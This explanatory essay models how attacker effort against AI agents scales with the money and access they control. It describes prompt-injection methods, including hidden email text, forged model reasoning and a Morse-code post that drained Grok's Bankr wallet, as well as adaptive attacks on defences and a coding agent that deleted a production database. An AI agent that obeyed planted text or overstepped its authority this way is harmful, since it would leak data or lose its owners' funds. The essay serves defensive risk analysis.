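# How adversarial effort against AI agents scales with the value they control

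## AI agents that hold money or access, and why people attack them

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as sending a payment, running code or replying to an email, whereas a chatbot only writes answers. The term has no settled definition, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, offers a workable one: a system that pursues a goal for its user with the help of outside tools. The system is built around a large language model, a program that continues text. Ordinary software called the harness passes the model's output to the tools as commands, then adds the results to the text the model processes next. This cycle repeats until the task is complete.

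An agent can lose only what people entrust to it, and they now entrust agents with a lot. Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC, offers wallets that let an agent hold, spend and trade funds by itself within a spending policy the user sets, according to its product documentation, *Agent Wallets*. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase sells a similar product that lets users cap what an agent spends in a session and control the size of each transaction, according to *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*, an article on the payments news site PYMNTS.

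Firms including Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate are also giving AI agents corporate cards, which the agents use to pay vendors, book travel and buy supplies without an employee entering the details, as PYMNTS reported in *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026). In the same report, 52% of finance chiefs would take an autonomous system's advice on when to make payments or how much cash to keep at hand, but fewer than a third would let it move money between budgets. JPMorgan Chase, however, blocks agents that try to shop with card details a customer has given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

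Much of an agent's authority is over things other than money. An agent with access to an inbox can read confidential mail and write in its owner's name. One with access to a code repository can change software that other people run, and one that holds passwords or access keys can do whatever those allow. An agent's stake is everything it has the authority to move, read or change, expressed in money where possible. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from five countries treat these privileges as determining the level of risk. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and giving an agent a company card is hard to reconcile with that advice.

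### Why a model follows text it should only read

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a typical attack. A user asks an agent to go through recent email and draft replies to meeting requests. One message, apparently from a vendor, contains instructions in white text on a white background. The user can't see them, but the agent reads them like any other text and follows them, forwarding confidential messages to an outside address before it drafts the replies.

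These attacks work because a language model receives the owner's request, the email and the output of every tool as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models work with. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) states that no hard boundary in the architecture isolates instructions from data. The US standards agency NIST (2025) likens the flaw to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison gives false comfort. He argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that databases handle commands and data differently, so programmers could enforce the separation and largely end the problem. A language model only predicts the next token, so there may be no separation to enforce. He calls it an "inherently confusable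 deputy", meaning a privileged helper that an outsider always has some chance of talking into misusing its privileges.

Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping each stretch of text in role tags, which label it as the user's words, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning, and by training the model to give each role its proper authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models internally distinguish roles by these tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to tell, from the model's internal activity, which tag surrounded a passage. Because the wording never varied, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening. Text written in the style of the model's reasoning was classified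 as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the entire conversation was tagged as the user's words.

The same team also attacked agents that were asked to summarise a web page and had access to a command line and a local file of secrets. A fake user command hidden in the page worked in 0 to 2% of tries on every model but one. Adding forged reasoning in the model's own style raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. In another test, the researchers rewrote such forgeries in neutral prose without changing the argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. These models date from 2025 and newer ones resist better, but the result explains why a defence trained on earlier attacks can fail against a new phrasing.

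### Jailbreaks, injections and attempts

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer has trained or told it to refuse. Prompt injection means placing instructions in an agent's input to make it act for the attacker. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the agent himself, as a customer might when chatting with a shop's refund agent. In an indirect one, he hides the instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page, a shared document or an email. NIST calls an attack direct if it comes from the system's primary user and indirect if it comes from a third party, in which case the user is often the victim.

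Writers use the term "jailbreaking" loosely. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, uses it only for a later stage of an injection attack, when the planted text overcomes the model's safety training. Injection is the main worry for an agent with a wallet, because the owner has little reason to steal his own money. The essay lists data theft and fraud among the attackers' goals and mentions agents manipulated into sending cryptocurrency to an attacker. The 2026 theft from the wallet of Grok, xAI's chatbot, was an attack of this kind.

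OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective prompt injections now resemble social engineering, which gives people plausible reasons to do the wrong thing. One such email, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked half the time in tests against ChatGPT when the user asked for research on the day's emails. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer caps the refunds because it expects some customers to lie.

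An attempt is one try at making the agent do what the attacker wants, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that work. Both can be hard to count, because hidden text does nothing until an agent retrieves it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) calls retrieval the bottleneck of indirect injection. An attacker has to plant a page whether or not any agent ever opens it. Laboratory tests that put the text directly in front of the model skip retrieval, so they overstate the success rate an attacker should expect per planted page.

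Attack success rates also depend on whether they count single attempts or repeated ones. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each test environment against its browser agent running Claude Opus 4.5 with safeguards on, and 1.4% of the individual attacks succeeded. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is higher. For the later Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios and 2.0% after 15 attempts on a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan.

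Attack success rates vary most with who is attacking. An adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing how the target responded. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks that generate candidates, score them against the defended model and refine the best. Most of the defences had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero, but most failed more than 90% of the time in these tests. Two of them, which work by marking out trusted text or repeating the user's request, had let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but let through over 95% under the adaptive search.

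Those figures don't show how much effort an attack takes, and a success rate means little without that information. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power, and they state that they did not set out to learn how hard any given defence is to break. A study can easily specify a smaller effort, as *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) does by limiting its adaptive attacker to ten rounds of queries to the defended agent.

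Someone who has tested an attack and found that it works reliably can make money from it without stealing. Some vendors pay a reward, called a bug bounty, to people who report flaws to them. Companies called exploit brokers buy working attacks on software and resell them, mostly to governments. Both kinds of payment put a price on attacks.

### Other ways to the same money

An attacker can exploit what an agent controls by tricking the model or by breaking the software around it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An intruder compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, these actions look like the trusted agent's normal work. An attacker who steals the agent's access keys can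 pose as the agent and doesn't need the model at all.

A fraudster can also use an ordinary phishing message to deceive the people who work with an agent, such as the employee who approves its payments or the developer who maintains it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares prompt injection to phishing, except that the target is a model instead of a person.

The routes of attack overlap. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a compromised tool can both run malicious code and feed injected text to the model. An attacker who wants the money will take whichever route is easiest. A very robust model therefore protects a stake only when getting around the model by bribery, phishing or hacking would take more effort than the stake is worth. Few injection attacks on an agent may mean only that its passwords were easier to get.

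### When an attack pays

An attack is worthwhile to the attacker when the chance of success times the gain exceeds the money and effort it takes. This simple rule is enough for most purposes, though formal models of attackers add detail.

Suppose an agent holds 100 dollars, each attack attempt costs 5 dollars, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds and empties the account. The average attempt brings in 1 dollar, so attacking loses money. If the same account held 1 million dollars, the average attempt would bring in 10,000 dollars and still cost 5. An attack breaks even when the account holds the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, which is 500 dollars here. At 5 dollars an attempt, attacking the million-dollar agent would lose money only if fewer than one in 200,000 attempts succeeded.

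Four quantities go into an estimate of this kind:

- *V*, the extractable value: the part of the stake that one successful attack turns into gain for the attacker. If a spending cap limits the loss to 200 dollars, the average attempt on the million-dollar agent earns 2 dollars and no longer pays, provided the attacker cannot come back for another 200 tomorrow.
- *c*, the cost of an attempt in labour, computing, fees and used-up accounts. It falls when one piece of work serves many targets. If an attacker plants a page that thousands of agents read, and a try comes to 10 cents, even the 100-dollar agent is worth attacking.
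- *q*, the attack success rate.
- The chance of being caught, and what that costs the attacker. A 1% risk per attempt of losing accounts worth 1,000 dollars adds 10 dollars to the expected cost of each try, which in the example triples the break-even stake to 1,500 dollars.

Published tests of agents mostly report *q*. In the example, the same model with the same *q* of 1% gave ample protection to one balance and close to none to the other. Anthropic writes of its own results that a 1% success rate still represents "meaningful risk". The amount of risk depends on what the browser is logged in to.

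The attack success rate *q* also rises as *V* grows. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's AI standards centre, CAISI, describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once. NIST warns that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that actors with more time, resources or luck would find, and a larger stake attracts attackers with more time and resources. An attacker after 100 dollars has reason to try a few known tricks and move on, while one after 1 million can afford to hire specialists for months, rehearse against a copy of the agent and discard every version of the attack that fails. The success rate he eventually achieves may be very different from the one in the vendor's test report.

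## Estimating what a hijacked agent is worth to an attacker

An agent that controls $100,000 is usually worth less than that to an attacker. The attacker has to withdraw the money, prevent its recovery, convert it into something spendable and stay hidden, and may lose part of it at each stage. Counting the whole balance as extractable value therefore overestimates the attacker's gain, often by a large amount.

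### From the balance to the proceeds

Transfer limits reduce the amount an attacker can steal, provided the attacker can't lift them, and approval rules can reduce it to nothing. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) had a Claude model operate an international bank's website the way malicious code in a customer's browser might, and it reliably worked through the menus to order a $500 transfer. A real attack would have stalled there, because the bank requires a second confirmation before paying a new recipient.

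Banks can also undo many payments. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) points out that US rules guarantee consumers their money back when someone steals their bank password, and that a customer can repudiate any transfer the thief made with it. Thieves therefore need mules, who receive the stolen money in their own accounts and send it on by an irreversible method. When the bank takes back the first transfer, the mule bears the loss. Mules were scarcer than passwords, which kept stolen passwords cheap. A login to an account with 5,000 dollars in it sold for 5 dollars, according to Softpedia's article on the research.

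Once a cryptocurrency wallet has signed and broadcast a transfer, getting the money back depends on counterparties, public pressure or the police, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. Exchanges can still freeze stolen coins that reach them. In a report chapter republished by Asia Times, Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, suggests this may be why scammers' money has steadily moved away from the large exchanges. The risk of freezing is also why launderers advertise their speed.

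Stolen tokens may also be hard to sell, because offloading a large holding in a thin market drives the price down. In 2026, an OpenAI employee's agent, Lobstar Wilde, which managed its own cryptocurrency token, accidentally sent its entire holding of some 52 million tokens to a stranger on X. The stranger had asked for about 320 dollars' worth of another currency. The operator valued the tokens at about 450,000 dollars, according to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026). Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* puts them at about 250,000 dollars and reports that the stranger could sell only about 40,000 dollars' worth. That is 9 or 16% of their value on paper, depending on the valuation.

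Laundering further reduces the thief's proceeds. Chainalysis describes dealers who sell "Black U", cryptocurrency that they openly advertise as stolen. In late 2025, these dealers cleared transfers above 10,000 dollars in 1.6 minutes on average. Their customers sometimes pay 10 to 20% less than the standard rate because they risk seizure and prosecution. The thief loses at least that discount, plus the dealer's cut.

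Finally, someone may identify the thief. If he then returns the money, *V* falls. The risk of prison or lost accounts belongs in the cost of the attack instead, and including the same risk in both *V* and the cost would count it twice.

The table applies these deductions to an invented agent with a balance of 100,000 dollars.

| Deduction | Assumption | Dollars left |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer limit | 20,000 leaves before the owner reacts | 20,000 |
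| Reversal and freezing | a quarter of the money is lost this way | 15,000 |
| Thin market | the sale brings 80% of the quoted price | 12,000 |
| Laundering | 15% discount | 10,200 |
| Identification | one thief in five returns everything | 8,160 |

Here *V* is about 8% of the balance. If each attempt costs 5 dollars and 1% succeed, the attack is still profitable, because the average attempt brings in 82 dollars. With a balance of 5,000 dollars and proportional deductions, an average attempt would bring in about 4 dollars and lose money, even though the balance is ten times the break-even stake of 500 dollars.

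### The Grok and Bankr theft

The theft from Grok's wallet on 4 May 2026 involved most of these deductions. Bankr is a cryptocurrency trading service that carries out instructions people post on X in ordinary language. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. Bankr's founder said in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* that nobody at xAI administered this wallet. Whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the money, so anyone who could get Grok to post the right words could, in effect, control it too.

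The attacker first expanded the wallet's authority by sending it a Bankr Club Membership NFT, a digital token that serves as a membership card. Holding the token let the agent bypass the standard transfer limits, according to *How Grok got prompt-injected* (Rivera Campos, 2026). BitcoinWorld's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain* says the security firm SlowMist found that Bankr granted such high-risk permissions to anyone who activated a membership. In CryptoSlate's account, the attacker instead identified a membership token in the wallet before he struck. Either way, an estimate of *V* based on the wallet's default limits would have been far too low.

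He then posted a message in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it. Grok's public reply contained the decoded instruction and tagged Bankr's bot, which treated the reply as a valid order and sent three billion DRB tokens to the attacker's address. An earlier version of the bot had ignored Grok's posts to prevent this kind of attack, but the developers dropped that block when they rewrote the software.

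Estimates of the stolen tokens' value range from $150,000 to $200,000. SlowMist estimated $174,570, AMBCrypto's *AI-linked wallet drained via prompt injection in Bankr exploit* gives a range of $155,000 to $180,000, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives about $200,000. All of these estimates are for the same three billion tokens, so they differ only in the assumed price per token.

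The thief could not count on receiving any of these sums. He moved the tokens to a second wallet and quickly sold them. Crypto News Live's *How a Free NFT Drained $174K From Grok's Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that the price fell by 15 to 20% in the following hours, though it is a blog post and a weak source for the figure. An article on the exchange MEXC's site also reports that the token crashed and then recovered. SlowMist's 174,570 dollars would have shrunk to about 140,000 if he sold everything after a 20% fall, or to somewhat more if he sold on the way down.

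The attacker then returned most of the money. Bankr's founder put the share at 80%, while SlowMist put it at 80 to 88%, paid in USDC and the cryptocurrency ether. SlowMist describes the rest as an unofficial bug bounty. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, calls the whole incident theft and says the attacker offered to return 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details.

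How much he could have kept depends on what that 80% refers to. He could have kept 40,000 dollars, which is a fifth of the highest valuation, or 18,000, which is 12% of the lowest. But if he returned 80% of what the tokens were worth before the sale, and the sale cost him 20%, he kept nothing.

An unidentified thief would have kept much more, between about 112,000 and 157,000 dollars, after a laundering discount of 10 to 20% on proceeds of 140,000 to 175,000. Being identified cost this attacker more than selling into a thin market and laundering the proceeds would have cost together. For a similar wallet, it is safer to assume the unidentified thief's figure, because that much money can attract people who are better at hiding.

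### Repeated thefts and shared flaws

*V* can go back up if thefts go unnoticed, because the attacker can steal again. If the owner notices each theft with probability *p*, the attacker can steal 1/*p* times on average, including the theft the owner notices. For example, if an agent's company card has a limit of 200 dollars per payment and the owner notices one false payment in ten, the attacker can expect to make ten payments, or 2,000 dollars. Lowering the limit helps less if the owner is more likely to overlook small payments.

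He can also sell whatever he has no use for, such as the agent's access keys or the emails it let him copy.

The largest addition comes from using one attack on many agents. Carlini and colleagues, adapting an earlier model of ransomware, write the value of an attack as:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the attack

For agents, the profit per victim is *V*. If *N* agents read an injection and a share *q* of them obey it, the attack has *qN* victims. If the attack costs *D* to develop, it is worth *qNV* − *D*.

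Suppose an injection costs 10,000 dollars to develop, works on one agent in a thousand, and earns 50 dollars from each agent that obeys. The attacker can expect to earn 5 cents from a single agent but 50,000 dollars from a million, for a profit of 40,000 dollars. When thousands of agents share a flaw, the usual error is for an owner to count only his own agent and conclude that nobody would bother to attack it. The opposite error is to count every user's agent, including those that won't open the planted text before the vendor blocks the attack.

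Carlini and colleagues use the equation to explain why criminals concentrate on popular software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users probably costs much less to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. The same reasoning favours attacks on widely used agents.

A mass attack usually extracts less from each victim than a targeted one. Tailoring a theft to each person has traditionally taken too much human labour, so mass attackers go for whatever nearly every victim has, such as card numbers. The same agent can therefore have a small *V* in a mass attack and a much larger *V* in a targeted one.

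An attacker who controls most of an agent's money may still gain very little. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) planted false news items in a simulation of trading agents, each with 20,000 dollars to invest. One optimistic item made an agent place orders for 16,000 to 17,000 dollars. The attacker has no direct access to that money, but can profit by buying before the agents do and selling at the price they push up. The study estimates this profit at about 10 dollars per agent, and the attacker needs his own capital and brokerage account to make it.

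If 10,000 agents read the same news feed, one item posted by an attacker would steer about $160 million of orders and earn him about $100,000, assuming the profit per agent stayed the same at that scale. Writing and posting the item costs almost nothing. An estimate of his profit based on the value of the orders would be 1,600 times too high, and one based on a single agent would miss nearly all of it.

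### Access that is not money

Many agents hold passwords, files or network access instead of funds. For these agents, a starting estimate of *V* is the price criminals charge one another for similar data or access.

Common stolen data is cheap. SOCRadar's *2026 Dark Web Price Index* (2026) lists personal records such as phone numbers and addresses at about $1 to $4 and stolen payment cards from about $5, and attributes these prices to years of mass breaches that have flooded the market. Cloud computing logins don't cost much more. Their average price fell from $11.74 in 2022 to $10.23 in 2024, according to IBM research that Nadeau (2024) summarises.

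Access to a company's network costs far more. The security firm Rapid7 tracks brokers who break into networks and sell access, often to ransomware gangs. In the second half of 2024, the average asking price was just over 2,700 dollars, and 39% of sales were between 500 and 1,000 dollars, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*. A year later, the average had reached 113,275 dollars, according to Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026).

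That jump is a poor guide to what an ordinary network is worth, because Rapid7 had added two forums to its sample and one of them, DarkForums, had far higher prices than the rest. On the other, the invitation-only RAMP, the average price was almost $6,400 for companies with average revenues of about $440 million, or roughly $15 per million dollars of revenue. The RAMP figure is more plausible for a typical company, although two sellers posted nearly four fifths of the offers there. All of these are asking prices, and the revenue figures come from the brokers.

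An agent that runs with administrator rights is also likely to be worth more than the same agent on a restricted account. Of the offers of access for which Rapid7 recorded a privilege level, 43% came with the rights of an ordinary network user and 32% with those of an administrator of the whole network. Offers of an ordinary account on a single machine had disappeared, which Rapid7 interprets as a sign that buyers want access that lets them spread quickly.

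Resale prices are best treated as a lower limit on *V*. The buyer of a $6,400 network login still has to carry out the extortion and may fail or go to prison, so the price is discounted for that work and risk. An attacker who can do the work himself should value the access more highly.

Stolen data is also only worth searching if the secrets in it are worth more than the search costs. Carlini and colleagues looked for passwords and card numbers in half a million old emails from the energy company Enron. An ordinary scanning tool cost $1.50 to run, while a language model cost $60 to $100 but found many more secrets. They calculated that the model was the better choice if a password was worth more than 40 cents or a card number more than $4.48. At SOCRadar's starting price of about $5, card numbers would only just have justified using the model.

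In the same emails, a more capable model inferred from one employee's messages that he was having an affair with a colleague. Searching the whole collection that way would have cost several thousand dollars in 2025. Such a secret has no list price, and its value depends on how much the victim would pay to keep it quiet, so a blackmailer may value an executive's email agent at many times the price of a stolen login.

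### The owner's loss and attackers with other motives

The owner's loss can be larger or smaller than *V*. A bank customer whose bank refunds a theft loses nothing, while the thief still gains at the mule's expense. The operator of Lobstar Wilde gave away tokens worth at least 250,000 dollars on paper, but the recipient could turn only a fraction of them into cash. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted a start-up's production database and all its backups, according to Giskard, the AI testing company that published Rivera Campos's article. Nobody had attacked the agent, and nobody gained from the deletion. The owner's loss determines how much the owner should be willing to spend on prevention, but only the thief's gain matters for predicting how hard he will try.

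That holds for attackers who want money, the only kind Carlini and colleagues model, though they mention others with different motives. The Morris worm, an early program that spread itself across the internet, was written out of curiosity, and the hackers who relabelled the US Justice Department's website the "Department of Injustice" in 1996 acted out of ideology. Other attackers steal trade secrets, disrupt services or disable an adversary's infrastructure.

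For saboteurs and spies, *V* is the most they would pay for the result. Most of the deductions for theft don't apply to a saboteur, because he doesn't have to sell or launder the tokens or data he destroys. If he wants to hurt the owner, his *V* may come close to the owner's full loss. A spy's *V* depends on the information, but he has little reason to spend 50,000 dollars on an injection if a broker sells access to the same files for 6,400.

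Attention is the hardest motive to value in money, because it has little to do with how much money the agent controls. A famous chatbot that controls none may draw more attacks than an obscure payment agent that controls a lot.

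## Predicting how much a rational attacker will spend

An attacker after 500,000 dollars has no reason to plan on spending more than that, but he might spend far less. In simple models, the total effort such a prize attracts ranges from 1% to 90% of its value. As the prize grows, spending in one model stops rising once the attack is worthwhile, while in another it rises in proportion to the prize. The predicted spending depends mostly on when the attacker learns whether an attempt has worked and on how many others are after the same money.

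### Trying until an attack works

Suppose each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *q*, however the earlier attempts went. An attempt is then worth *qV* − *c* to the attacker. A failure leaves him where he started, so if the first attempt was worth making, the next one is too, and he continues until he succeeds. That takes 1/*q* attempts on average and costs *c*/*q*, so:

expected profit = *V* − *c*/*q*

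The attacker never starts if *V* is below the break-even stake, *c*/*q*. Above it, his expected spending no longer depends on *V*. In the earlier example of 5-dollar attempts and a 1% success rate, he spends 500 dollars on average whether he is taking 600 dollars or 1 million. The actual amount varies a lot, and about one campaign in twenty needs more than 300 attempts, or 1,500 dollars.

Most attacks also have a start-up cost. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) models attackers who try to fool image-recognition software. They first pay for intelligence about the target, equipment and perhaps a copy of the model to practise on, then pay a running cost for each attempt. The start-up cost affects whether someone looks into an attack at all, but not whether he goes ahead once he has paid it. If preparation costs 10,000 dollars, the agent in the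 example has to be worth 10,500 dollars to attract a newcomer, but only 500 to attract someone who already built the tools for another job.

Attackers don't know *q*, and some will guess badly. An attacker who believes that 10% of his attempts will succeed, when the true rate is 1%, will calculate a break-even stake of 50 dollars. He'll attack an agent worth 100 dollars and, if he persists until he succeeds, lose 400 dollars on average. So an agent that isn't worth attacking can still attract attacks, at least until attackers correct their estimates.

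Attackers learn from failure, and many will give up. Suppose an attacker starts with even odds that either *q* is 1% or nobody can trick the agent at all. Each failure makes the second possibility more likely. He should stop when the probability he still gives to the first, multiplied by *qV*, falls below *c*. For a prize of 10,000 dollars, that happens after 293 failures, which cost 1,465 dollars. For a prize of 1 million dollars, it happens after 757 failures, which cost 3,785 dollars. He therefore makes only 2.6 times as many attempts for a prize 100 times larger. His willingness to give up helps the owner only if the agent is hard to trick. If *q* is in fact 1%, the agent has about a 5% chance of resisting all 293 attempts.

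### The risk of getting caught

Now suppose that after each failure the attacker has a chance *d* of being caught, which costs him *L*. He fails with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected penalty per attempt is (1 − *q*)*dL*, and the attack pays only if:

*qV* > *c* + (1 − *q*)*dL*

If the attacker has a 1% chance of losing 1,000 dollars after each failed attempt, the break-even stake in the example rises from 500 to 1,490 dollars. The earlier estimate of 1,500 dollars also included this risk on successful attempts.

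Detection helps even against attackers it doesn't deter, if catching them stops them. With the same numbers, the average campaign then ends after about 50 attempts instead of 100, and the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls from certainty to about 50%. Banning accounts is weaker. If a platform bans half of the accounts that fail, and each costs 20 dollars to replace, the break-even stake is again 1,490 dollars, but an attacker who finds the prize worth the expense can buy another account and continue.

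An attacker can also avoid detection by choosing a different attack. *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection Against Rational Attackers* (Khodabakhsh and Akhtar, 2021) studies people who try to fool face-recognition systems with fake faces. In its model, the attacker learns from trial and error, and from other attackers, how often the system detects each kind of fake. If the costs are similar, he uses the kind it detects least. The defender should therefore improve the lowest detection rate instead of the average. A filter that catches 99% of nine kinds of injection and 20% of a tenth has an average detection rate of 91%, but an attacker who knows about the tenth kind can use it and be caught only 20% of the time.

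Nagaraj and Lee of the Federal Reserve argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) that more detection can increase the harm done by attacks that defenders can't see. They consider an attacker who divides a fixed amount of effort between a monitored route and an unmonitored one, both with diminishing returns. For example, suppose harm grows with the square root of effort and the two routes start out equally productive, so the attacker divides his effort evenly. If monitoring then halves the return on the first route, he puts 20% of his effort into that route and 80% into the unmonitored one. Harm through the unmonitored route rises by 26%, although total harm falls by 21%.

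That result depends on the attacker having a fixed amount of effort. If he can buy as much effort as he likes at a constant price, he spends on the unmonitored route until another dollar no longer earns back a dollar. Monitoring the other route doesn't change that point, so no effort moves to the unmonitored one. A salaried team that has to fill its year with attacks resembles Nagaraj and Lee's attacker, while a freelance thief who can take other work is closer to the attacker who buys effort as needed.

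### Paying before the result is known

An attacker who tries to trick a refund agent in a chat knows within seconds whether it worked, but one who plants instructions in hundreds of web pages may have to pay for all of them before any agent reads one. A thief who expects the owner to fix the flaw after a single failed attempt also has to spend the money before he tries.

Suppose that spending *e* gives a success probability of 1 − exp(−*e*/*k*). The constant *k* measures how hard the target is: spending *k* gives a 63% chance of success, and each further *k* removes 63% of the remaining chance of failure. The attacker's expected profit is:

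*V*(1 − exp(−*e*/*k*)) − *e*

He should keep adding money until one more dollar raises the expected gain by exactly one dollar, which happens when (*V*/*k*)exp(−*e*/*k*) = 1. Solving for *e* gives:

best spending = *k* ln(*V*/*k*), if *V* is greater than *k*

If *V* is less than *k*, even the first dollar brings back less than a dollar, and he spends nothing.

With *k* at $5,000, a rational attacker would spend about $11,500 to win a $50,000 prize and about $23,000 to win a $500,000 prize. The attacker's chance of failing at the optimum is *k*/*V*, so spending only doubles for a prize ten times as large because the second $11,500 raises the chance of success only from 90% to 99%.

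Independent attempts produce nearly the same success curve, with *k* equal to *c*/*q*. At 50 dollars an attempt and a success rate of 1%, *k* is 5,000 dollars. An attacker who sees the result of each attempt can stop at the first success, so he spends 5,000 dollars on average and always succeeds eventually. An attacker who must commit the money in advance spends 23,000 dollars on the 500,000-dollar prize and still fails 1% of the time. Delaying or hiding the outcome of an attempt therefore makes an attack more expensive even if *q* stays the same.

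The slow growth in spending depends on the exponential curve. If the chance of success is instead *e*/(*e* + *k*), which approaches certainty more slowly, the best spending is √(*kV*) − *k*, or about 10,800 dollars for the 50,000-dollar prize and 45,000 for the 500,000-dollar one. The two curves' results differ by only 6% for the smaller prize, but the second gives almost twice as much spending for the larger one. Both curves may fit data from modest attacks equally well, so such data may be little help in predicting how much effort a large stake will attract.

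### Several attackers and one prize

A lone attacker has to overcome only the agent's defences. If others want the same money, he also has to get there first, and each attacker's spending gives the rest a reason to spend more. Economists often describe such races with a model named after Gordon Tullock, in which a contestant's chance of winning is his share of everyone's spending. If attacker *i* spends *e*ᵢ and all the attackers together spend *S*, his expected profit is:

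*V* × *e*ᵢ/*S* − *e*ᵢ

Another dollar from him is worth *V*(*S* − *e*ᵢ)/*S*², and he stops when this equals 1. If there are *n* identical attackers, *S* is *n* times what each one spends. Substituting this gives:

spending per attacker = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

total spending = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*

Two attackers together spend half the value of the prize, and ten together spend 90% of it. For a prize of $100,000, each of the ten spends $9,000 and expects a profit of $1,000. If the prize grows tenfold, so does their total spending.

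A larger prize can also draw in more attackers. If entering the contest costs 1,000 dollars, a prize of 100,000 dollars supports ten attackers, because with ten, each one's expected profit just covers the cost of entry. A prize of 10 million dollars supports a hundred, who together spend 99% of it.

The basic contest assumes that somebody always wins, so it cannot represent an agent that resists every attacker. It also predicts that a single attacker would spend almost nothing. Adding the agent's resistance, *k*, to total spending, *S*, fixes both problems, and each attacker's chance of winning becomes *e*ᵢ/(*S* + *k*). With one attacker, the optimal amount to spend is √(*kV*) − *k*, as before. If *k* is $5,000 and the prize is $500,000, one attacker spends $45,000, while ten spend about $446,000 in total. For a prize that large, the number of attackers affects total spending far more than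 whether *k* is $5,000 or zero.

In laboratory versions of the contest, players commonly spend more than these formulas predict, sometimes so much that they lose money on average. One explanation is that people enjoy winning. If beating a famous agent is worth $2,000 to someone, he will treat a $1,000 prize as a $3,000 one, but the same enjoyment adds little to a $1 million prize. People may also enjoy the attempts themselves, which lowers *c*. Someone who would happily pay to solve the puzzle has no break-even stake. The Freysa game, in which players paid to try to talk an AI agent out of its prize money, is a natural test of the contest model.

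Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, study players who overestimate how much their own effort matters. When overconfidence is low relative to the number of players, an increase raises spending, and the total can exceed the prize, but when it is already high, an increase lowers spending. In both cases, more overconfidence brings more players into the contest. A defender who wants to allow for misjudgement should therefore expect more attackers, though each may try less hard.

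Rivals who meet repeatedly may instead hold back. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models two sellers who can each plant text that makes an AI search engine favour their product. If both succeed, the answers get worse, users lose trust, and the market shrinks for both sellers. Attacks with a moderate success rate can then be more tempting than attacks that nearly always work, because they cost less and are less likely to ruin the market. A defence that cuts a high success rate to a moderate one can therefore encourage attacks. This risk applies mainly to manipulation by people who expect to keep doing business in the market, since a thief who plans to empty a wallet and disappear has no reason to care whether the market shrinks.

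### Why most targets go unattacked

All of these models assume that the attacker has already picked a target. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, asks how attackers choose their targets. He points out that two billion internet users can't each face a determined attacker of their own, since users would outnumber even two million attackers by a thousand to one. Most people with poor security escape harm because nobody with a suitable attack ever tries it on them.

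Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* divides attacks by how their costs grow. In a scalable attack, doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* gives the example of phishing, where ten million emails cost hardly more than five million once the attacker has his equipment in place. In a targeted attack, every victim takes work, so the cost rises in proportion to the number of victims. The targeted attacker reaches far fewer people and has to earn more from each. According to Herley, he therefore needs value that is visible from outside and concentrated among a few people. Wealth fits this well, since by Herley's figure fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average. The attacker ignores everyone else, because attacking them would lower his return.

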